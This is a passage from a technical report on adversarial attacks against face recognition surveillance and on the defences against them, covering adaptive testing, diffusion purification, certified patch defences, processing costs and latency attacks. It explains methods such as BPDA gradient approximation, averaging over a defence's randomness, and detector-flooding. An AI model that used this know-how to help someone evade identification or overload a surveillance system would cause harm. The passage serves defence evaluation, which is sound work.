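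Tremoço and colleagues describe rejecting attacked images as an easy addition to existing systems. This makes sense for access control, because the gate stays closed until the person removes their glasses or a member of staff steps in. In street surveillance, rejecting an image does not stop the person from walking on.

Discarding flagged faces can turn a failed evasion into a successful one. Suppose a wanted man's patterned mask prevents a match in 73 of 80 frames, and the seven frames in which he is matched fall within a run of ten. A system that requires seven matches in ten frames would raise an alert. If a detector correctly flagged the mask in all 80 frames and the software discarded those faces, the system would raise no alert. An ordinary mask that triggered the detector would have the same effect.

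Discarding poor images has the same problem. Fang, Liu and colleagues mention a study in which leaving out some low-quality pictures improved presentation attack detection, and object that this avoids the difficulty of surveillance footage. Leaving out such pictures may improve a detector's published error rate, but it also removes people who are far away or have turned their heads.

A surveillance system should therefore keep comparing a flagged face with the watchlist. If the face matches, the system can warn the officer about possible impersonation. For this purpose, only faces that trigger an alert need to be checked for an attack. With ten alerts among 10,000 passers-by, a false-flag rate of 3.47% would add a mistaken warning to about one alert in 29. Catching evaders, who trigger no alert, would require checking all 10,000 faces.

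### What to do instead

Operators could send a flagged face to an officer, wait for better images or identify the person in another way. The table compares the effects of these responses with those of discarding the face. These effects are inferred from how the systems work, because the detector studies did not test what operators did after a flag.

| Response | Effect on an evader | Effect on someone who covers their face for ordinary reasons |
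|---|---|---|
| Discard the face | Escapes without an alert | No contact with officers |
| Flag for an officer | May attract attention, but remains unidentified | Repeated scrutiny, possibly a stop |
| Wait for better frames | Caught only if the attack fails or the covering comes off | No immediate contact, but the system keeps their images for longer |
| Use another identifier | Depends on what information the operator has | More data collection, or a request to show documents |

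**Flagging for an officer** gives a person the chance to notice that a face is actually a rubber mask. But at a false-flag rate of 3.47%, the officer would have to review 347 false flags for every 10,000 passers-by, compared with the College of Policing's usual limit of ten false alerts. If each review took 20 seconds, the 104,000 flags in the earlier example would take about 580 hours.

The officer would also need some idea of who the person might be. The system could show the closest watchlist entries even when they fall below the threshold, such as an entry that scores 0.78 when the threshold is 0.80. This could reveal an evader whose pattern had barely kept their score below the threshold. However, the system would then be applying a lower threshold to people in masks than to everyone else, so they would face more false matches. Like Shaun Thompson, they might be stopped even if officers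 doubted the match.

**Waiting for better frames** is less intrusive. It would probably work well when blur or a passing reflection caused the flag, and it could help if the person moved out of an adversarial light. It does little against a mask or make-up worn for the whole walk past the camera. It also means keeping data about people who have not matched anyone. The Metropolitan Police's system currently deletes such data immediately.

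When a face seems to have been attacked, another identifier is easiest to check at an entrance, where staff can ask for a ticket or an identity document. On a street, software could use clothing or body shape to find the person on the next camera and try their face again there. Matching clothing or body shape links the two sightings but doesn't provide a name. Recognising someone by their walk would require an enrolled recording of it, which a watchlist of portraits doesn't contain. People can also attack the software that detects and tracks bodies.

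All three responses affect some people much more than others. A detector that reacts to face coverings would flag the same people repeatedly, whereas random errors would spread false flags over the whole crowd. If 2% of 3 million passers-by wore a face covering and the detector flagged 90% of them, it would produce 54,000 flags. A woman who wears a face veil for religious reasons, or a man who wears a medical mask because of a weak immune system, could trigger a flag every time they walked to work. Asking them to uncover would demand much more of them than asking someone to take off sunglasses.

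Make-up is even harder to judge, because people use it to cover scars and birthmarks as well as for decoration. In the corridor trial by Guetta and colleagues, the designed make-up was no heavier than the random make-up. A detector that flagged heavy make-up could therefore miss the evaders and flag people who just wore a lot of it.

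## Testing defences against an attacker who knows them

A new defence often does well against old attacks because they were not designed to get past it. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, can produce very different results. In tests on small general images, better attacks cut one defence's accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1% and another's from 47.2% to zero. Researchers have also run adaptive tests on several face defences, but only on digitally altered still photographs.

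### How a defence can hide its weakness

Most attack software follows the gradient, so a defence can look strong simply because it makes the gradient useless. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before the image reaches the recognition model. Changing a pixel from 52 to 53 has no effect, because both round to 50. The gradient is zero, so the software can't use it to choose which way to change the pixel. The model is still vulnerable, because a larger change, such as from 52 to 56, would round to 60 and alter its input.

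Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). As *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) summarises, they identified three types of hidden gradient and proposed a way round them called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces it with something smoother when calculating the gradient. The simplest replacement treats the defence $g$ as if it left the image unchanged:

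$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\ \approx\ \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the recognition model and $L$ measures how well the attack is working. In the rounding example, the approximation shows whether a brighter pixel would help the attack. If so, the software keeps brightening the pixel until it passes 55 and the rounded value jumps to 60.

Gradients can disappear because of sharp cut-offs like this one, because of randomness, or because a long chain of calculations shrinks them to almost nothing. The face defences described earlier include all three. The patch finder RADAP has sharp cut-offs, the random-piece detector makes random cuts, and a diffusion purifier removes noise in many successive steps.

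Against a random defence, an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time. The attacker therefore looks for a change that works well on average:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(g_{r_k}(x+\delta))\big)$$

Each $r_k$ is one set of random choices by the defence, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. Suppose a defence picks one of three filters at random. One pattern always gets past the first filter and never past the others, so it succeeds a third of the time. A second pattern gets past each filter 70% of the time. A tester who tried only the first filter would choose the first pattern and overestimate the defence, because the second pattern succeeds more often when the filter is random.

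An adaptive test can still be a poor one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. No standard attack suits every defence, so testers have to work out which part a defence depends on and attack that part. An attack on a patch finder has to make it miss the pattern, while an attack on a detector has to keep the face's score too low to be flagged and still prevent a match.

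Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that can detect some weak attacks. An adaptive attack should never do worse than an ordinary one, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on an attack that ignores it. Allowing larger changes to the image shouldn't make an attack less successful either.

Published tests sometimes fail these checks. Liu and colleagues tested SAC, an earlier patch-covering defence, on faces with adversarial patterns in irregular blobs. Its accuracy was 21.8% against an attack that did not take SAC into account and 26.3% against one that did, so the higher figure overstates the protection. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a new attack that left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy, although an earlier attack, allowed half as much change per pixel, had reduced it to 42.15%. The paper attributes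 the 69% to poor gradients in the new attack, not to the defence.

### Better attacks on diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because calculating the gradient through every step can require too much memory. Some testers used BPDA instead. Others used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving for the gradient numerically but can be inaccurate.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated the gradient through a shortened purifier that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The gradient was approximate, but it guided the attack much better. They tested this on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and averaged over 20 random runs. The table shows the percentage of pictures the system still classified correctly. DISCO and SODEF are not diffusion methods, and Lee and Kim could calculate SODEF's gradient directly.

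| Defence | Earlier method | Accuracy with earlier method | Accuracy with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.8% | 49.3% |

The model had an accuracy of 53.7% without SODEF, so the defence seemed to raise accuracy by about four percentage points when it actually lowered it by about four. Using a well-known attack did not prevent overestimates either. AutoAttack, a set of attacks many researchers use as a standard test, left DiffPure with an accuracy of 63.6%.

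*DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% using a different method from Lee and Kim's, so a peculiarity of their method is less likely to explain the fall they found. *ADBM* (2024) also judged earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. It reports accuracies of 45.83% and 41.21% against an attack using the full gradient, for purification with two ways of removing the noise. According to *FlowPure* (2025), researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, and a later attack called DiffHammer is stronger than these earlier methods.

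A thorough test can require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* also reports an attack through all nine steps of a shortened purifier, which reduced accuracy to about 20% after an adjustment for errors on clean images. The attack took two days on two A100 data-centre processors. Computing demands still affect how researchers test new defences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used BPDA because the full gradient was too demanding to compute, and left one competing defence out of the adaptive test because it required too much computation.

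None of these purification tests used faces. A purifier placed before a face recognition model would hide gradients in the same way, but accuracy could fall by more or less than in these tests. The image attacks also used faint pixel changes, so they are more relevant to stored footage and watchlist pictures than to what someone wears in the street.

### Patch defences and independent tests

A defence's results can depend on who tests it. SAC marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then enlarges the marked area to cover the whole patch. Its developers report in *Segment and Complete* (2021) that it can remove patches even under strong adaptive attacks. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested it independently in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), adaptive attacks bypassed it easily.

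One benchmark tested eleven defences for pedestrian detectors against 94 types of patch. Under ordinary attacks, average precision was 30.7% without a defence, 60.9% with SAC and 76.5% with NutNet, the best of the eleven. But NutNet was more susceptible than DIFFender, which had scored only 56.2% under ordinary attacks, to adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. A ranking based on ordinary attacks is therefore a poor way to choose a defence against adaptive ones.

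Zheng and colleagues found that a defence called PAD remained relatively robust, partly, they suggest, because its complex model makes gradients hard to use. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. But complexity and randomness can also hide a weakness, as they did in the purification tests, so a better attack might still succeed.

The explanation given for Jedi, which looks for unusually varied pixels, is a stronger reason for confidence. An attacker can make the adversarial pattern less varied to evade Jedi, but this also makes it less effective against the pedestrian detector. An attacker with better gradients would still face this trade-off.

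Liu and colleagues found that an adaptive attack reduced SAC's accuracy on faces from 30.8% to 14.4% for glasses and from 79.2% to 69.8% for face masks. SAC seems to have held up fairly well for masks, but the failed check on irregular blobs suggests that the attack may have been too weak. In the same study, gradient smoothing's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points for glasses, compared with about seven on general images in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*. Both studies compared gradient smoothing with the testers' own defence, so the testers had little reason to perfect the attack or to protect the older method.

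### What "adaptive" means in the random-patch study

Xie and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it targets their detector as well as the recognition model. Their software minimises

$$L=L_{\text{sim}}+\alpha L_{\text{cls}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

For evasion, $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity between the attacked face and the original. $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises detection, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ keeps the pattern smooth. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the attack prioritises fooling the detector.

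When the attacker knows only the strategy, the software designs the pattern against one detector and tests it on another with a different network, which makes it a transfer attack. When the attacker has the detector, the software both designs and tests the pattern on that detector.

Even the test with full knowledge was probably not the worst case, because the attack gave little weight to fooling the detector. Trying to avoid detection barely weakened evasion. Compared with an attack that ignored the detector, the average similarity rose from −0.055 to −0.049 for the hat and from 0.20 to 0.22 for glasses. All four averages are well below the threshold of 0.38 in the corridor trial of printed masks, so the attack could have given much more weight to fooling the detector and still evaded a system with that threshold. The paper also doesn't describe averaging over the random cuts.

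### An audit of the face defences

The table covers the main face defences discussed so far. "Unknown" means the evidence discussed here does not settle the question, though a test may exist elsewhere. "Everything" means both the defence and the recognition model.

| Defence | Adaptive test, and who ran it | What the attacker knew | Digital or physical | Stills or video | Parts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
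| Training on faint changes | Yes, Yang and colleagues in *RobFR* | Unknown | Digital | Stills | Recogniser, which includes the defence |
| Training on rectangles | Yes, Wu and colleagues, then independently Tong and colleagues | Apparently everything | Digital | Stills | Recogniser, which includes the defence |
| JPEG compression, gradient smoothing, SAC | Yes, independently by Liu and colleagues | Everything | Digital | Stills | Defence and recogniser |
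| Blur, median filter, fewer colours | No, in Mahmoudifar's test | Recogniser | Digital | Stills | Recogniser only |
| Diffusion purification of faces | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RADAP | Yes, its developers, Liu and colleagues | Everything | Digital | Stills | Patch finder and recogniser, but unknown for split and fill |
| PatchCleanser on faces | Unknown | Unknown | Digital | Stills | Unknown |
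| Random-piece detector | Yes, its developers, Xie and colleagues | Strategy only, or everything | Digital | Stills | Detector and recogniser |
| Detectors in the 2025 IJCB competition | No, in the organisers' test | Neither the detectors nor the teams' models | Digital | Stills | A substitute recogniser |
| Presentation attack detectors on SuHiFiMask | Unknown | Unknown | Physical | Video footage, scored by image | Unknown |
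| Joint physical and digital detectors | Unknown | Unknown | Both | Unknown | Unknown |

The table marks PatchCleanser as unknown because Liu and colleagues report the same accuracy for it with and without an adaptive attack, to two decimal places, for every pattern. They may not have designed a separate attack on its covering procedure. The table omits Paik and colleagues' certificate for small changes because its proof covers every attacker who keeps changes within the limit.

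None of the adaptive tests in the table had a person wear a pattern designed against the defence, and none attacked the face detector, tracker and alert rule together with the defence. The corridor trials used people and video, but the systems they attacked had none of these defences.

### What an adequate video test would involve

An adequate test would measure whether the attacker avoids an alert, and the attack would aim at the whole system:

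$$\min_{M\in S}\ \Pr_{\theta,r}\big[A(V_\theta(M),r)=1\big]$$

Here $M$ is something a person could wear, chosen from an allowed set $S$. $V_\theta(M)$ is the video of one walk under conditions $\theta$, such as pose and lighting, and $r$ is any randomness in the defence. $A$ equals 1 if the system, including its face detector, tracker, defence, pooling of frames and alert rule, raises an alert for the right person.

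An alert either happens or doesn't, so $A$ hides the gradient as rounding does. Testers therefore need to measure how close the system came to an alert. Under a rule of seven matches in ten frames, they could find the seventh-highest score in every ten-frame window and take the largest of these. The system raises an alert if this value reaches the threshold.

Testing the parts separately could give the wrong answer, because whether a defence works can depend on the alert rule. Suppose a randomised defence has a 90% chance of failing in each frame, independently of the other frames, and the system recognises the person whenever the defence succeeds. Over a track of 80 frames, a single-frame rule would almost always trigger an alert, while the 7-in-10 rule would almost never do so.

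Testers should state in advance how many designs, software queries and rehearsal walks the attacker may use. They should then fix the design and count every final walk. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, counting only the best of three, as Jiang and colleagues did in their projector test, would give an apparent success rate of 66%.

The final walks should involve many people, several copies of each pattern, and different days, cameras and lighting. If a system catches all 30 people in a trial, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 100 people in a larger trial, that limit falls to about 3%. Repeat walks by the same people help measure how reliable an attack is, but they can't replace testing more people.

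Each person should walk past the camera with a bare face, wearing an ordinary covering, wearing an adversarial pattern designed without considering the defence, and wearing one designed to defeat it. Running the same videos with the defence switched off would show how much it helps. Footage of people who aren't attacking the system would show how many false alerts and flags the defence adds.

Independent testers should have the complete software, including the defence, and enough time to design an attack. They should also publish the attacks that failed, because a developer's report that nothing worked is much more convincing if readers can see what the testers tried.

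### Would a real evader know this much?

Testing against an attacker with full knowledge probably exaggerates the danger from a typical evader. Someone walking past a police camera has no copy of the model, receives no scores and may not know that a defence exists. This knowledge matters, because the random-piece detector missed far fewer patterns when the attacker knew only the strategy.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the target defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used only one public purifier to build faint attacks, then tested them on eight others. The attacks succeeded in 80.4% of cases on average. This is strong evidence that keeping a purifier secret may offer little protection, and the paper warns that switching randomly between similar purifiers may not help either.

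This result may not apply to a street camera. All the systems used the same image classifier, so only the purifier was unknown to the attacker. The tests used general images, and the attacks altered their pixels directly. Transfer also depended on the defence. Between different adversarially trained classifiers, similar attacks succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average.

Keeping a system's details secret may not stop worn patterns either. In open-set tests by Tong and colleagues, attackers who knew neither the network nor its training data succeeded in up to 79% of cases, though the systems tested had no added defence.

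An attacker who could buy the software would have an advantage over one relying on transfer, because they could test patterns on their own copy for as long as they liked, even without seeing its internals. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their forehead patch using only similarity scores, and a product that shows its scores to customers would give an attacker the same information. Success on the purchased copy would not guarantee success in the street, because the police might use a different threshold or version.

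A leak would be more serious, because the attacker could then calculate gradients through the defence. One capable person could also design a pattern and sell it to people who know nothing about neural networks. Operators should therefore ask for separate results for an attacker who relies on transfer, one who has bought the product and one who has full knowledge of the system. The transfer result is closer to an ordinary evader's chances today, and the full-knowledge result indicates what could happen after a leak.

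### Searching old footage with newer models

Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that time can favour the defender, in this case a company that trains face recognition models on photographs posted online. Some people alter their photographs before posting them, hoping to disrupt these models. But once the company has copied the photographs, their owners can't update the protection. The company can wait for a model that resists the alterations, or train one on photographs altered with the same tool.

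A person in recorded video has the same problem, because they can't change what they wore. But the argument is weaker when the pattern covers the face. A later model might learn to ignore the pattern printed on a mask, but it would still have to identify the person from their eyes and forehead.

The corridor trials roughly indicate how much a later search could recover. If a later model treated the adversarial fabric mask like an ordinary one, it might recognise the wearers in about 53 to 55% of frames instead of 5.72%. If it treated the designed make-up like random make-up, the rate might rise from 1.22% to 33.73%. A newer model might do better because it also recognised partly covered faces better, but nobody has shown this by searching the corridor footage again.

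Whether a better model can counter a light attack depends on what the camera recorded. If infrared light only made the detector miss the face, a better detector might find it in the same recording. But no later model could recover the missing detail if the light was so bright that the sensor recorded part of the face as plain white.

Investigators also need the original footage. If a system has stored only embeddings or cropped faces, a newer model can't find faces that the old detector missed. An operator who deletes the video soon afterwards loses the chance to search it again with a better model, though deletion protects passers-by from repeated searches. A later match comes too late to stop someone who has already walked past the officers.

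Every new search exposes innocent people to another chance of a false match. If a camera films 10,000 people a day and the operator keeps the footage for 30 days, the stored footage contains 300,000 appearances. Even if only 0.1% of them produced a false match, investigators would have 300 to check each time they ran a new model.

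## Running defences at camera speed

Surveillance software has to process faces as fast as the cameras deliver them. With two cameras in a moderately busy place, that leaves about 10 milliseconds per face. Adversarial training and simple filters add little or no processing time, but diffusion purifiers took 0.2 to 25 seconds per image in published tests. A slow defence can still be useful for searching recordings or checking selected frames, though an attacker who knows how the system selects frames may be able to exploit that knowledge.

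### Ten milliseconds per face

The corridor system tested by Guetta and colleagues had two full HD cameras, each recording ten frames a second. Suppose each camera always has five faces in view. If $c$ is the number of cameras, $r$ the frame rate, $n$ the number of faces in view and $g$ the number of processors working in parallel, the time available is

$$\text{time per face}=\frac{g}{c\,r\,n}=\frac{1}{2\times10\times5}\ \text{s}=10\ \text{ms}$$

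With twenty faces in view of each camera, the system has 2.5 ms to process each face. The defence gets only part of this time, because the software also has to find, align and recognise the face.

Recognition alone used to be much slower. When Grother and colleagues tested 36 algorithms submitted in 2015, converting one still photograph into the numbers used to compare faces took 0.06 to 1.49 seconds on a single processor core. Only a small minority could process video in real time on one core, although many of the more accurate ones could handle one video stream on a multi-core server. The test did not use graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster, so its times are a poor guide to current systems. But crowding still affects speed. When the researchers made people queue under a camera, recognition improved, but processing took up to three times as long.

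### Delay and throughput

Delay is how long the system takes to produce a result for one face, and throughput is how many faces it processes per second. A system with too little throughput falls steadily behind. If 100 faces arrive each second and the software processes 50, it has a backlog of 180,000 faces after an hour, and a face that arrives then will wait an hour to be processed.

Adding processors increases throughput without shortening the delay. A defence that takes 0.2 seconds per face could keep up with the two cameras if 20 processors shared the work, but each result would still arrive 0.2 seconds late. This would hardly matter to an officer, because the alert rule in the corridor trial already required seven recognised frames, which take at least 0.6 seconds to record. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover only 28 centimetres during a 0.2-second delay, compared with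 24 metres during a 17-second delay.

A GPU can also process several faces as a batch. If one face takes 8 ms and a batch of ten takes 20 ms, the average falls to 2 ms per face, but no result is ready before 20 ms. Batching suits certified defences that make copies of a face with different parts covered, because the software can process all the copies together. It helps less with diffusion purification because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so purifying ten faces together may increase throughput but won't make any of them ready sooner.

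Grother and colleagues list acceptable delays of seconds for access control, minutes for surveillance of a transport terminus and hours for investigating a bank robbery. Ten minutes of footage from the two cameras would contain 60,000 face images. At 0.2 seconds per image, one processor could purify them all in three hours and twenty minutes, which an investigator might accept, but at 5.5 seconds per image it would need nearly four days.

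### What each defence costs

Adversarial training adds no time per face. A filter such as blur adds a simple calculation, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* treats its own filter's running time as negligible. A detector or patch finder usually adds one run of a second network, which can be smaller than the recognition model. The random-piece detector of Xie and colleagues needs nine runs, one for each piece of the face.

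The table gives times for other defences, all measured on general images. The papers used different images and probably different hardware, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Images | Time per image | Compared with 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, based on filtered versions of the image | ImageNet | 0.4 ms | 0.04 times |
| PatchGuard, certified | ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet | 16.6 ms, including classification | 1.7 times |
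| Derandomised smoothing, certified | ImageNette | 387.9 ms, including classification | 39 times |
| DBLP, fast diffusion purification | General collections | 0.2 s | 20 times |
| NADD, diffusion purification | ImageNet | 1.2–24.7 s | 120–2,470 times |
| DiffPure, diffusion purification | ImageNet | 5.52–17.07 s | 552–1,707 times |

The figures for DiffPure come from *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence. At the lowest of the three noise levels tested, DiffPure would need 552 processors to keep up with 100 faces a second. It also needed about 7 GB of GPU memory, compared with 0.03 GB for DRIFT. DRIFT's time of 0.4 ms is so short that it may be an average over a batch, in which case it measures throughput and is a poor guide to delay.

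*PatchGuard* (2020) gives a fairer comparison because it reports times with and without the defence. The undefended network took 12.1 ms per image, and the defence added 4.5 ms.

Face images might be quicker to purify than ImageNet images because they are smaller. In *NADD* (2026), the shortest setting took 1.2 seconds on ImageNet and 0.5 seconds on the much smaller images in CIFAR-10. A face image of 112 by 112 pixels is between the two in size, so purifying it would probably still take at least 50 times as long as the time budget allows.

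### Whether faster purification is weaker

NADD's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of diffusion time steps. Each step takes about 0.12 seconds on ImageNet, so even one step would take 12 times the time budget. Researchers have therefore tried to train models that need far fewer steps.

*DBLP* (2025) reports purifying an image in 0.2 seconds, with better robustness than earlier methods, and says this makes real-time purification feasible. Papers in this area use "real-time" loosely, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* applies it to a filtering stage that counters many attacks in under a second. Neither method would be fast enough for one processor to handle two cameras.

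Using fewer purification steps can greatly reduce robustness. *VideoPure* (2025) compared purifiers for video classification on one GeForce 3090 GPU. The times it reports are presumably per clip.

| Purifier | Time | Average defence performance |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, slower sampling (DDPM) | 37.8 s | 70.6% |
| DiffPure, faster sampling (DDIM) | 3.0 s | 49.8% |
| DDIM inversion | 5.2 s | 17.0% |
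| VideoPure | 8.5 s | 82.3% |

The faster version of DiffPure took less than a tenth of the time, but its robustness fell by about 21 percentage points. A faster defence is not always less robust, since VideoPure beat the slower version on both speed and robustness. But VideoPure's tests included attacks with BPDA, the approximation that had made several image purifiers look much stronger than they were, so a better attack might reduce the 82.3%.

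A purifier with fewer steps may also be easier to attack, because calculating gradients through it takes less memory. The same saving makes thorough testing easier, so developers of fast purifiers have less reason to rely on approximate attacks when testing them.

### Cheaper certificates

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes how PatchCleanser covers parts of an image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions. With $k$ covers, the classifier runs $k$ times if all the predictions agree, but may run up to $k+mk$ times if $m$ of them differ from the majority. With 36 covers and three differing predictions, the total could rise from 36 to 144. Someone wearing a pattern that makes the predictions disagree could therefore slow the system down even if the defence worked.

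Using fewer covers saves time, but Xiang and colleagues point out that each must then be larger, which hides more of the image and can make the classifier less accurate.

CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, needs only one round. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of covers, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But CertMask can use a very large number of covers. For its test with a 3% patch, the paper's formula gives

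$$\left\lceil\frac{3\times224}{56-39}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{2\times224}{56-39}\right\rceil=40\times27=1{,}080$$

The image is 224 pixels wide, each cover is 56 and the patch is about 39. The factors 3 and 2 ensure that six covers hide each possible patch. A two-round method with 32 covers would need about as many runs as CertMask in its worst case, but only 32 when the answers agree. Hiding each patch only once would reduce CertMask's total to 196 runs. This change raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 78.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.5% to 82.0%. Even at 1 ms per run, 196 runs would take nearly 20 times the time budget.

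Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, avoid repeating the whole calculation. They estimate that many certified defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network once, then applies the covers to its output and repeats only the last part. This works if each number in that output depends on a small region of the image. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, regions $r$ pixels wide and a spacing of $s$ pixels between regions, the patch can affect at most

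$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

positions in each direction. If $p=32$, $r=17$ and $s=8$, it affects six of the 28 positions across a 224-pixel image. If every region covered the whole image, the patch could affect all 28.

Small regions also prevent the network from relating distant parts of the picture, so gaining speed this way reduces robustness somewhat. The fastest versions of PatchCURE run at about the speed of an undefended model and have certified accuracy more than 18 percentage points above that of earlier fast defences, but they are less robust than PatchCleanser. Small regions could be a particular disadvantage for faces, because the distance between the eyes and mouth may be important for telling people apart. All these certificates also have the limits described earlier for large face masks and watchlists.

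### Recognition on the camera

Some cameras can recognise faces on board instead of sending video to a server. If the two cameras did this, each would handle 50 face images a second and have 20 ms to process each image. But a camera's chip is usually slower than a server GPU and has less memory, so a purifier that needs 7 GB would be poorly suited to it.

Times measured on a GPU may not carry over to such a chip either. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent object detector, calls this the "export gap". Some operations take negligible time on a server but become the main source of delay on chips designed for whole-number arithmetic. One is softmax, which produces the learned frame weights described earlier. Transformers also use it, so they might slow down more than other networks.

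Developers often round a model's numbers to fit it onto a small chip. This could change how the model responds to an attack, so they would need to repeat the robustness tests with the rounded version.

On-board processing does have an advantage for defences, because a patch finder on the camera could work on the image before compression blurs the edges of a pattern. In the corridor trial, each camera compressed its video to at most 1,280 kilobits a second before the system analysed it. A camera could also run a check that needs little computing power and send only suspicious faces to a server for a slower defence.

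### Attacks that aim at delay

An attacker can try to slow the system down rather than cause errors. Many object detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then remove duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. The simplest version compares every pair of boxes, so 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing an image's pixels could create enough false boxes to slow this step, while the detector still found the real objects.

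*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Groundswell that increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 but raised processing time only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The detector also lost 82% of the objects it had originally found, which made the attack conspicuous.

*Overload* (2023) argues that removing duplicates takes negligible time on powerful GPUs but significant time on small devices. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) proposes training detectors for such devices to resist these attacks. However, an independent re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, summarised by Gu, Gao and colleagues, casts doubt on the practical danger. Four attacks tested on 15 detectors did not transfer between detector versions or sizes. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that, when duplicate removal runs on a GPU, the attacks could not create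 enough boxes to cause even a 100 ms delay.

Some newer detectors have no duplicate-removal step, but false objects can still slow the tracker that follows. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on driving footage with a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The detector's speed stayed the same. With pixel changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, and every frame still met the 33 ms deadline. With changes of up to 32 steps, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

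These attacks altered the pixels directly. Gu, Gao and colleagues also describe two studies that used projectors to create false objects for driving systems. The reported delays averaged 2.5 seconds in one study and reached 8.1 seconds in the other.

A 2026 search of arXiv found no delay attack on a face recognition system. The closest work on faces, *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016), studied how to make a detector report one extra face without people nearby noticing, and did not aim to cause delay. But a face system may have an additional weakness, because it computes an embedding for every detected face. If an attack added 50 false faces to every frame from both cameras, the load would rise from 100 to 1,100 faces a second, leaving 0.9 ms for each. Running a slow defence on every face would make the backlog worse.

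The obvious protection is to limit the number of faces the system processes per frame. The limit has to apply before the most computationally demanding step, since discarding results afterwards saves no work. *TrackFlood* tested a limit on the detections entering the tracker, which largely restored the speed but also removed some real objects. In surveillance, a removed object could be a wanted person's face, so an accomplice who flooded the detector might help that person evade recognition without causing any delay.

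### Defending only some frames

A person who stays in view for eight seconds appears in 80 frames, but an operator could choose to run a slow defence on just one of them. With ten people in view of the two cameras, an average of 1.25 tracks would end each second, leaving 800 ms to process each track. A purifier that takes 0.2 seconds would fit easily. Even DiffPure, which takes 5.52 seconds, would be practical for searching the footage later, because ten minutes of footage would contain about 750 tracks and take 69 minutes to process.

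The run-time studies described here did not test defending only selected frames of face video, so the effects on security have to be inferred from how the selection rules work. The simplest rule is to defend every tenth frame. If the system requires seven matches in ten frames, this rule fails against an evader, because the defence can restore at most one match in each window. The operator would have to count defended frames separately and require fewer matches among them.

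Defending every tenth frame also gives an impersonator nine undefended frames in every window, more than enough for seven false matches. Choosing the defended frames at random would make them harder to predict but would usually still leave enough undefended frames for those matches. Requiring a match in a defended frame before raising an alert would help against impersonation, but it would give evaders another way to avoid an alert.

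Choosing the sharpest or most frontal frame would probably improve recognition of ordinary passers-by. But an evader who knew the rule could try to design their pattern to work best in such frames. The system also can't know which frame is best until the track ends, so waiting for it could delay an alert by several seconds.

A third option is to defend only faces that look suspicious. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) does something similar to protect image generators. It measures how far each picture still appears to be from clean and runs more rounds of purification on those above a threshold. For a camera system, the average time per face would be

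$$t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{recognise}}+q\,t_{\text{defend}}$$

where $q$ is the share of faces that receive the slow defence. If checking takes 1 ms, recognition 5 ms and purification 200 ms, $q$ can be at most 2%. The 3.47% false-flag rate of BioLab's detector would raise the average to 12.9 ms even without any attacks, while Team-Roma's 0.43% would keep it at 6.9 ms. An attack that got past the check would also avoid the purifier. Somebody could instead trigger the check deliberately, perhaps with a group of people in patterned masks, to overload the purifier.

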